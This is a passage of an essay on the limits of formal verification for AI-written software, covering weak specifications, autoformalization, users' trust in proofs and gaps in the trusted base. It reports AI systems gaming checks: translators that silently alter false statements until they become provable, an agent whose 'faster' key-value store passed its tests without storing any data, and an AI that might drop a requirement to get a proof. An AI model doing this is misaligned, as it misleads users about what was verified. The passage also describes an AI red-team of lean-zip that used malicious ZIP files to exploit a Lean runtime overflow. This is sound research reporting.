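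Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions, even though the process that produced them included expert review. One was for the problem of finding a number's first and last positions. The answer should be −1 and −1 if the number is missing, but the postcondition also accepted other negative numbers, such as −9 and −8.

The method works only on postconditions that software can turn into a program. One that quantifies over infinitely many values, for instance, cannot be checked by trying them all. Post2Exe converted 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and people reviewed the other 152 by hand and found 13 more that were incomplete. On LeetCode, the tool could not convert 5.3% of the postconditions for easy problems and 18.0% of those for hard ones.

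Checking specifications remains laborious even where proving has become cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 each. They had first translated the benchmark's 1,007 specifications into another form and wanted to check that none had become weaker. They could confirm this for only 658 using the test answers. They relied on reviews for most of the other 349. Some of these reviews covered only samples, and none found errors.

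A tester can also change the program instead of the answers and check whether it still verifies. If two programs meet the same specification but give different answers to the same input, the specification is weak. Silva and colleagues automated the search for such pairs. One of their examples is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the number not be negative. The tool replaced the whole method with "return 0", which still verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original gives 462 and the replacement gives 0.

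An AI had labelled this method's specification strong in the dataset that contained it. Silva and colleagues showed that 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in the dataset's single-method files were weak. They also found 19 specifications that human annotators had wrongly labelled strong in a smaller dataset. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) used a similar technique on 794 real-world Dafny programs and identified five weak specifications after examining a subset of the results by hand.

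Some researchers score a specification by the share of deliberately broken programs it rejects. But an incomplete specification can also score high. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) compared this score with human judgement on 20 specifications. The ones people considered complete rejected 91% of the broken programs on average, and the ones they considered incomplete rejected 77%.

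Changing the program also cannot expose a specification that is strong but wrong. If the postcondition is "every share is exactly `total div n`", the verifier will reject any program that gives a different answer, including the repaired splitter. Trying the postcondition on 34, 33, 33 would reveal the mistake, but only if someone knows that this is a correct split. In VeriContest, the correct answers come from programs that the competition websites had accepted. Someone who has just described a new app to an AI usually has no such program.

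## Turning what a user wants into a formal specification

A specification can miss part of what a user wants even when the task is as familiar as sorting a list of numbers. *The Specification Spectrum*, an Imperial College London essay on how programmers tell AI what to build, includes a short automatic test for a sorting function. The test generates random lists of whole numbers, runs the function on each, and checks that no number in the result is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

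A correct postcondition for sorting a list of numbers is that the output is in ascending order and contains each number exactly as many times as the input does. Requiring only that the output be in order and contain the same numbers isn't enough, because [1, 3] could then pass as the sorted version of [3, 1, 3]. For whole numbers, the correct postcondition allows only one output. But if the user wants to sort a guest list by age, two guests of the same age could go in either order. If the list is alphabetical, someone has to decide whether "adam" comes before "Zoe", because many programming languages put capital letters first.

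### Why no proof can settle the match

A proof connects one formal statement to another, so a verifier can prove that code meets a specification or that one specification implies another. It cannot prove that a specification matches what the user wants, because what the user wants is not a formal statement. Part of it is in a sentence such as "split the bill fairly", and the rest is in the user's head.

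Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurs more than once. Each reading has a precise postcondition, and an AI could write a program for either one that a verifier would accept. The verifier cannot determine which program the user wanted. Writing down the user's intent formally, so that a machine could make the comparison, would produce a second specification, which someone would also have to check against the intent.

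Testing a specification on particular right and wrong answers, as in the previous section, can still give evidence of how well it captures the user's intent. People can therefore estimate this match, called *specification fidelity*, but a machine cannot certify it.

### From a single test to a full specification

Lahiri proposes a research programme called *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. These range from very partial to complete:

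- A *test* gives the expected result for one input. For example, 100 cents among three people should come to 34, 33 and 33.
- A *code contract* is a condition that the program checks every time it runs. If the shares ever fail to add up to the total, the app stops with an error before anyone pays.
- A *logical contract* is a condition that a verifier proves for all allowed inputs, like the postconditions in the earlier sections.
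- A specification in a *domain-specific language*, a small formal language for one kind of task, can be complete enough for software to generate the program from it.

The 3DGen system is at the complete end of this range. Its AI agents read the published descriptions of network protocols and write formal descriptions of their data formats, which other software turns into code that is correct by construction. It has produced code for 20 standard formats. Engineers had already agreed on what they wanted from these formats and published it, whereas the user of a bill splitter has not.

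Partial specifications take less work to write and can still be useful. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by AI models from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. An older tool had missed some of the bugs they caught.

Lahiri also gives an example of a weak specification that expert reviewers labelled strong. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny for finding the elements two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice, so an empty result always satisfies it. Changing "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" fixes this.

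### Asking the user about one case

Only the user knows what they intended, so Lahiri wants each question put to them to yield as much information as possible. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped build, generates several candidate programs from the same request and looks for inputs on which they produce different outputs. The user then answers questions about those inputs.

Every plausible bill splitter would divide $90 among three people as $30 each, so asking the user about that case wouldn't help choose between candidates. For 100 cents, one candidate might give 33, 33 and 33, another 34, 33 and 33, and another 34, 34 and 34. The system could ask whether 34, 33 and 33 is right. If the user agrees, it discards the other two candidates and keeps the answer as a permanent test.

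In a small study, 15 professional developers used TiCoder on short programming problems. They were right 84% of the time about whether AI-written code was correct, compared with 40% without the tool, and they found the work less mentally tiring. The participants could all read code, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for people who can't, though questions about cents require no programming knowledge.

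The method depends on the candidates disagreeing. If all of them drop the leftover cent, the system will not ask about it. Generating enough different candidates also takes a lot of computation for large programs. Each answer settles only the case the user was asked about, so a user who approves 34, 33 and 33 has not said who should pay the extra cent.

### Translators that correct what they translate

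Most measurements of how well AI translates ordinary language into formal language come from mathematics, where researchers call the task *autoformalization*. Mathematical writing is usually more precise than a request for an app, so it should be easier to translate.

Even there, a small change in word order can make a statement trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a theorem that certain functions reach a maximum. One version is faithful, one omits a necessary condition and is false, and one swaps "there is" and "for every". The swap is like changing "there is someone in the room at least as tall as everyone else" to "for everyone in the room, there is someone at least as tall". The second statement is true in any room, because each person is as tall as themselves. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed, and an AI could prove the trivial one.

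*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures without asking people to check every translation. The researchers took 12,784 steps from written solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and had an AI model alter each step to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both the true and the false versions into Lean, and another AI tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step can be proved, the translator has changed the step's meaning, which the researchers call *silent correction*.

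One altered step assumed that 3^*x* = 5 and replaced the original's 45 with 51. The translator Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number, but the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Because the assumption could never hold, the false step became provable, just as any program can be verified if its precondition is impossible. Kimina had correctly declared *x* to be a real number when translating the original step.

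All four systems trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of the four at translating true steps, also corrected false ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made such corrections much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training a system to produce provable Lean teaches it to repair its input. When they altered the steps with simple fixed rules instead of an AI model, Goedel's translations of the altered steps were provable 9 to 11 percentage points more often on the harder sets, although a few steps altered this way may still have been true.

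The method can only establish a minimum failure rate. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score despite discarding the content of every step.

In *LeanSide* (2026), human experts judged a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. They found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes do not match. Lean rejects such a product, so the system revised its translation until Lean accepted it. This fixed the student's mistake, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

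An AI that revises a specification until some program verifies may drop a requirement the user wanted. Suppose the user asks for a bill to be split into shares that are equal, in whole cents, and add up to the total. No program can do this for 100 cents and three people. With a faithful specification, every proof attempt would fail, and the user would learn that one of the requirements has to go. If the AI instead quietly drops the word "equal", or limits the precondition to bills that divide evenly, it will get its proof, but the user won't find out that there was a choice to make.

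Adding more AI reviewers does not reliably solve the problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but a Lean user who inspected them could not find one without a fatal error. This was one reader's verdict on one book, though other Lean users also criticized the project.

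Formalizing a text is difficult partly because some of its meaning depends on context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a 460-item benchmark for judging translations phrase by phrase against the surrounding material and unstated conventions. The researchers found it hard to match phrases to their formal counterparts when doing so required context. Requests for software depend on context too. "Add a 15% tip" could mean 15% of the bill before or after tax, and the usual answer varies from place to place.

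### A correct theorem and a different argument

Bastounis and colleagues focus mainly on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published the argument as a written paper and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem Lean checked is proved, but they dispute whether the Lean proof confirms the argument in the paper.

One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has. The closest result in the Lean code needs five more, so it is weaker. At another point, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments to reach different bounds. The paper could therefore contain a mistake in either passage even though the Lean proof is valid.

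In a smaller example, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorizes *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked the chatbot to write that argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which established that the claim is true, but the written proof was still wrong.

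This matters more to mathematicians than to someone who relies on a program, because mathematicians read proofs to understand why a result holds. The user of a bill splitter needs the right theorem and a valid proof of it, but the proof doesn't have to follow the route the AI described. The translation causes a problem for the user only if it changes the theorem itself, as silent correction does.

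### Is ambiguity harder than any computation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation in general is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from a definition that may not define anything. Take a polynomial *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) with whole-number coefficients. Then:

- Let *m* be the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ.
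- Let *r* = 1/(*m* + 1).
- Claim: (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The claim follows from school algebra if *r* exists. But if *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, every *n* has a solution, *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0. There is then no smallest *n* without a solution, so neither *m* nor *r* exists. Lean can still accept a translation of the claim, because its library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes *m* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and the claim becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

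Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the claim when *r* does not exist, so it has to find out whether *r* exists. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial with nine or more *x*'s. Nor can any algorithm solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Even with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem, finding out whether *r* exists would still be impossible in general. The device could determine whether a given *n* has a solution, but if every *n* has one, a search for an *n* without a solution would never end.

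Definitions with more alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" lead to still harder problems, and there is no hardest level. A translator that could handle all such definitions would have to solve problems from every level. This is precisely what "harder than any computational problem" means.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a translator that must always either translate faithfully or report that no faithful translation exists, for an infinite family of definitions built to be hard. It does not estimate how often a translator fails on ordinary requests. The result rests on the same 1970 theorem that rules out an algorithm for settling every formula about whole numbers, yet a few lines of algebra were enough for the repaired bill splitter. The result does not apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", or to one that writes the assumption into the claim, as in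 "if such an *r* exists, then …". Bastounis and colleagues might not call that conditional version faithful, since the original takes the existence of *r* for granted, but it would show the reader what the text assumes.

The ambiguity in most software requests is also of a different kind, because it comes from missing information. Even with unlimited computing power, a machine could not work out from "split the bill fairly" who should pay the extra cent, but the user could answer in seconds. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), which takes up the ambiguity result, treats an ambiguous sentence as a set of possible translations and requires the system to have a stated policy for handling them. A sensible policy for a bill splitter would be to ask the user who pays the extra cent.

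Default values, however, can cause the same trouble in software as in the polynomial example. "Each person's share" assumes that there is at least one person. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, so without the precondition that *n* is at least 1, a specification could set each share of a bill split among zero people to 0 without any error. "The customer's last order" and "the average rating" make similar assumptions, which fail for new customers and unrated products.

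### The database that stopped storing data

Some requirements are so obvious that nobody states them. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) reports a case that computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed the tests, but it no longer stored any data. The values in the tests followed a predictable pattern, so the new program calculated them instead.

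The written requirements did not explicitly say that the database had to keep whatever values its users supplied. A formal version of that requirement is:

*For every key k and every value v, if a user saves v under k and nobody changes it, a later request for k returns v.*

A verifier would reject the agent's program against this specification because the program ignores *v*. But if the precondition allowed only values that follow the pattern in the tests, the verifier could accept the program. Requiring a proof would have prevented the shortcut only if someone had thought to make the specification cover every value of *v*.

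*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Stoica et al., 2026) calls the difference between what people want and what they write down the *requirement gap*, and traces it to omission, ambiguity, conflict between requirements, and change over time. One of its examples of omission is a request to "put and get values", which leaves out whether the values must survive a crash. The formal requirement above leaves this out too, so a program that kept everything in temporary memory could satisfy it unless the specification mentioned power cuts.

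Banning every shortcut of this sort would be a mistake. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) argues that systems designed for everyone are slower than they need to be, and that AI agents can now build an entire system for a particular use. A program that exploits a pattern in the data is good if the data will always follow that pattern, but that depends on the user's plans, which the agent may know nothing about.

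A proof can also hold without covering something the user cares about. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) describes database engines that AI agents wrote and researchers at Cornell formally verified. Some of the code exploits how a standard speed test numbers its rows. This code gives correct answers on any database, but users whose rows are numbered differently should not expect the same speed.

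Unstated requirements are a common cause of failure. In *SWE-RPG and the Requirement Clarification Bottleneck* (2026), Zhou and colleagues tested coding agents on 163 tasks from 31 real software projects. The agents failed most often because they did not work out requirements that the task description left unstated, which caused more failures than faulty plans or faulty code.

### When there is no specification to find

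All of this assumes that the user's intent is definite enough to translate. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, argues that for most systems it is not. The exceptions include compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and the small cores of operating systems. People broadly agree on what these should do and can state it in fairly simple mathematics. These systems are also the best-known successes of formal verification.

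File compression is another favourable case. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. AI agents could try many ways to make the program faster because the proof had to pass again after each change. Even this specification is incomplete, since a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it. The developers need to measure compression and speed separately.

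Galois contrasts these cases with web browsers, word processors and the PDF document format. PDF has a well-maintained published standard, but many real documents break it. Users tend to blame the program that fails to open a document, so each PDF reader repairs faulty documents in its own way, and two readers may display the same file differently. Galois could not say whether most of the PDFs in a large collection were good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification neither matched what existing readers do nor captured what they ought to do.

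Galois's clients had similar trouble with their own systems. When the company asked for a specification, some offered two slides and others 7,000 pages. When Galois found that a system did not match its specification, the client might say that the difference didn't matter, or that the team had changed its mind six months earlier. Clients often had not thought about whether a specification should allow a particular behaviour until Galois asked.

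This is a strong argument against expecting a complete specification for an app, but a much weaker one against partial specifications. Galois itself points out that the programming language Rust can guarantee that a program has no memory errors even if nobody has specified its full behaviour, and that a single test is a useful partial specification. A restaurant app might have no coherent specification for its layout or suggestions but still have a clear one for whether the shares add up to the bill. A new app also has none of the old documents and competing readers that make PDF so hard to specify.

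The harder problem for intent formalization is that the user may not have decided what they want. Lahiri treats the user as the only source of right answers, but Stoica and colleagues note that people often discover what they want only by using the program. Someone who has never noticed that 100 cents cannot be split equally three ways probably has no opinion about who should pay the extra cent. Asking them prompts them to decide for the first time, so a specification written earlier could not have been faithful or unfaithful on that point.

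## When a proven property is not the reason a user needs

The repaired bill splitter has a valid proof that it meets a sensible specification, which requires the shares to add up to the total and no two to differ by more than one cent. But the code always gives the leftover cents to the people listed first. Suppose the same three friends, in the same order, split 1,000 bills of 100 cents each. The first friend pays 34 cents every time and the other two pay 33, so the first pays $340 in total and the others pay $330 each. Every split meets the specification, but a user who asked for a fair split may well object to the $10 difference.

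The specification covers only one bill at a time. A stricter one could require that, after any number of bills among the same people, no two people's totals differ by more than one cent. An app can meet it by assigning the extra cents in rotation, starting each time with the person after the last one who paid extra. After 1,000 bills, one friend would have paid $333.34 and the others $333.33 each.

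No version of `split(total, n)` could do this, because the function receives only an amount and a number of people. It has no record of who paid extra last time, so it always gives the same answer for 100 cents and three people. Choosing at random would be fair on average but wouldn't keep the totals within a cent. The AI would have to redesign part of the app to meet the objection.

So a proof can be valid and still not help the user. For it to help, three things have to hold:

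- *The theorem is true.* A proof checker can establish this, given its assumptions.
- *The user knows which theorem it is.* Nobody can learn this from the word "verified" alone.
- *The theorem bears on the user's decision.* This depends on what the user is deciding, so it can change while the theorem stays the same.

The theorem about the repaired splitter guarantees that nobody will pay over a cent more than anyone else on a bill. That gives someone splitting a single restaurant bill a reason to use the app. Housemates who plan to split their groceries for years need a further guarantee, which the theorem doesn't provide. The theorem is also irrelevant to someone deciding whether to trust the app with a card number.

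### What a programmer learns from "VERIFIED"

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs of programs would never give people the confidence that mathematicians get from proofs. They described a mathematical proof as a message that its author explains to colleagues, who look for holes in it, restate it in their own terms, use the result in their own work and gradually come to believe the theorem. This process catches errors, though slowly. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the flaw in an 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody explains a program verification to colleagues in this way, so people can only believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

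De Millo and colleagues then imagined that someone had built an automatic verifier anyway. A programmer feeds in 300 lines of code and comes back a few hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Even if the verifier has made no mistake, the programmer does not know how dependable or safe the program is, what limits it works within, or what happens outside them. They also feared that such a message would make people careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected verified programs to run without them.

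Anthropic's 180 million lines of accepted proofs show that they were wrong to think the programmer would never see that message. "Blind faith" also overstates the problem. Someone who believes a proof because a kernel accepted it is relying on a small program that many people have used and examined. There is still a social process, but it applies to the checker instead of each proof.

Another objection from De Millo and colleagues holds up better. They wrote that proving a program against its specification has value "only if the specifications and the program are independently derived". Suppose an AI writes the bill splitter and then adds to the postcondition that the people at the top of the list pay the extra cents. The proof will succeed, but it will only confirm that the program does what the AI made it do. Still, their condition is too strict as a general rule. "The shares add up to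 the total" is worth proving whoever wrote it, because anyone can see what it means and why they would want it. Independence matters most when the user cannot judge the specification.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper in a letter to the editor later that year, credits it with "some excellent observations" but thinks it offered a false choice between a reasonable engineer who ignores verification and a believer with completely unrealistic hopes for it. He concedes that there were quite a few such believers at the time.

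The philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no proof can guarantee the events a program causes in a physical machine. Critics answered in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides disagreed less than his original article suggested.

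Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument works only against someone who would give up testing. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and Newton's laws are accurate enough to land a person on the moon. The developers of seL4, the verified operating system core, still test it, partly to confirm that its interface is what they intended. The gap between a program and the machine that runs it is real, but it has nothing to do with the first friend's $10, because a flawless computer would charge the same shares.

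### Would anyone still need to read the code?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs so cheap that formal verification would become mainstream. People would describe the properties they want, and an AI would write the program and prove that it has them. Nobody would need to look at the code, much as programmers today ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. Less than a year later, AI was writing proofs at a scale and price that supported the prediction about cost.

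The comparison with compilers is less convincing. Programmers can ignore machine code because they can read the source code it came from. In Kleppmann's picture the specification takes over that role, so somebody still has to read it. Kleppmann accepts that this takes expertise and careful thought, and that the hard question will be whether the proof covers the properties people cared about. AI could help by translating specifications into ordinary language. The translation might lose subtleties, but Kleppmann considers that risk manageable. Reading the specification instead of the code would save an expert real work, but it would not help a user who can read neither.

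Even an expert who reads only the bill splitter's specification can miss that the first friend always pays the extra cent, because the specification allows any of the three friends to pay it. To find this out, someone has to read the code or run it a few times.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked but is uneasy about relying on the checker at all, and in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The essay draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Lean mechanizes the sceptic's role, but Friedman finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own scepticism, because people come to understand a claim by trying to refute it. For example, anyone who tries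 to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can cross at most twice.

Someone splitting a bill mostly just wants the right amount, though, and relying on authority for that is normal, since few shoppers test the supermarket's scales. A proof checker is also an unusually open authority because in principle anyone can run it again, but doing so can take a very large computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how Anthropic asked for an opinion on its 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

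Friedman's advice to try to refute a claim may be more useful to users when they apply it to the specification instead of the proof. They can ask whether a program could obey the rule every time and still treat somebody badly. A user could easily notice, for example, that a program obeying "no two shares differ by more than one cent" might charge the same friend the extra cent every time. A proof checker can't detect this problem because it has no information about what counts as treating someone badly.

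### Which theorem is it?

Buzzard wants people to find out exactly what a theorem is before they rely on a claim that Lean has checked its proof. The post gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake quickly.

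Other statements are far too long for that. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's expert-checked mathematics library. Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, and its Lean statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

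Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for such a theorem, because if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably lack a group that belongs on it, and the theorem would be false. A mistake that only made the list longer might go unnoticed. The same reasoning is much weaker for software, where a nearly empty specification is the easiest kind to prove. And while nobody can change which groups exist, an AI can change a program to fit a mistaken specification.

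The theorem proved in a paper's Lean code is sometimes not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena post reports that for about 38 of 290 results with such code, the Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Still, a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

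### Can people spot a wrong specification?

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer and the human check whether the question is the right one. Experiments suggest that people are not very good at checking the question.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten postconditions written by older OpenAI models. They saw a short function and a description of what it should do, and could assume that the function was correct. They correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident about both kinds, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

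About half of the postconditions were wrong, so a programmer's approval raised the chance that one was right from 50% to only about 59%. The researchers found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or practice at writing such conditions made people more accurate. Programmers who caught a wrong postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97.

The biggest difference was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, in order and without repeats. Of the people who saw the correct postcondition, 92% judged it correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one. The incorrect postcondition did not remove repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1], although the function correctly returns [1].

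Some of the postconditions came with a plain-English explanation. Overall, the explanations made no difference to accuracy, even when they were exactly right. When an explanation left out part of the condition, people felt more confident but judged 54% of the postconditions correctly, compared with 63% without an explanation. That difference was not statistically significant, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact explanations.

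The experiment is weaker evidence about proofs than these figures suggest, because every incorrect postcondition in it rejected some correct answer. If the code is right, a verifier will fail to prove such a postcondition, and the mistake will come to light. A proof gives no protection against a postcondition that is correct but too weak. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers tended to rate correct postconditions as more complete if they would catch more bugs by an independent measure. The correlation was only 0.18, which is a poor basis for trusting anyone's intuition about a particular specification, although they conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness.

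In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some with no training in formal methods, to judge specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Participants had to decide whether each one was valid, impossible to satisfy, or loose enough to let the team lose. Their average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would, on average, have scored slightly better.

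Participants who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they also tended to be overconfident. Participants were particularly bad at noticing when a specification allowed the team to lose. This is the same kind of fault as the bill splitter's, where the rule permits an outcome the user does not want. They did no better when the researchers replaced the symbols with English words or drew the specification as a decision tree. But the English version kept the formula's structure, so a freer explanation might have worked better.

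People's opinions of a specification are weak evidence too. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones for clarity and for capturing what a program should do. But the students did not have to find errors, and people in the Python experiment were just as confident when they were wrong. Judging concrete cases, as the developers who used TiCoder did, seems easier.

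Most users will never see a specification, only a label. Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, added a green "formally verified" icon and short explanations to some features of a password manager. Of ten people who used this version, five said the icon had to do with formal verification, and the other five took it as a general sign of security, for example that their passwords were safe. Six correctly named the password generator and storage as the verified parts, but three thought the whole product was verified, one of them because the icon appeared in several places.

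Carreira and colleagues interviewed ten people, too few to estimate how common these misunderstandings are, and suspected that their own explanations had blurred the difference between verification and security. In a later survey of 200 people, they described the guarantees instead of explaining verification. They found in both studies that verification made people more willing to use a password manager. The interviews suggest that some of this willingness comes from people who misunderstand what the proof covers.

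## Code, compilers, machines and models outside the proof

The app can still lose a cent even after a proof that the shares add up to the total. Suppose someone enters a bill of $19.99, and the app converts it to cents by multiplying by 100 and dropping any fraction. Computers usually store 19.99 as a binary fraction that is slightly too small, so the multiplication gives 1998.9999999999998, and the app passes 1,998 cents to `split`. This meets the precondition, and the shares add up to 1,998 cents, as the theorem guarantees, but the bill is for 1,999.

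The conversion lies outside the *verification boundary*, the line between the code a proof covers and everything trusted without proof. A fault in neighbouring code such as this gives the user a wrong answer but leaves the theorem true. The *trusted base* is everything that must work for the proof to hold in practice: the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime (support code that a language adds to every program), the hardware and the model of the environment. A fault there is worse because the theorem may then be false for the running program.

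### Attacking lean-zip

A test of lean-zip, the verified compression program, found both kinds of fault. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, and their round-trip theorem is:

*decompress*(*compress*(*data*, *level*)) = *data*, for every compression level and all *data* smaller than 1 gigabyte (1,024³ bytes)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes how a Claude agent spent a weekend in April 2026 trying to break the program. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up if it knew the code was verified. Claude's 16 fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 malicious files that imitated known attacks on zlib, the standard C library for the same format.

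Claude found no memory faults in the code that the proofs cover. The round-trip theorem can't fully explain this result, because it is about compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, and an attacker can send anything. In its report, Claude credited Lean's type system, which rules out many of the memory errors that C allows. The result is therefore partly evidence for writing programs in a safe language, whether or not there is a theorem about what they do.

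One of the two faults was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and had no theorems. Each header gives the size of the compressed data. Unlike the ordinary `unzip` program, the parser requested that much memory without first checking the number against the size of the actual file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

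The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It keeps the sum in a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the size in a ZIP header is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program writes past the end of them when it reads the file. This is an integer overflow, like the old binary search fault.

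A size check in the parser would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but the runtime fault affected every version of Lean up to then, so other Lean programs could still have triggered it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes another flaw in Lean's low-level code, in a function that cuts up text.

### Compilers, processors and attackers

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, but the proof did not originally cover the whole compiler. Gopinathan recalls that researchers tested CompCert in 2011 and found no bugs in the verified parts that optimize code, but some in the unverified front end, which reads in the program.

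A correct compiler can still break a property that the proof doesn't cover, such as timing. Suppose a program checks a four-digit PIN from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. A verifier could prove that it accepts the right PIN and rejects all others. But a wrong guess takes slightly longer to reject if its first digit is right. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the PIN one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

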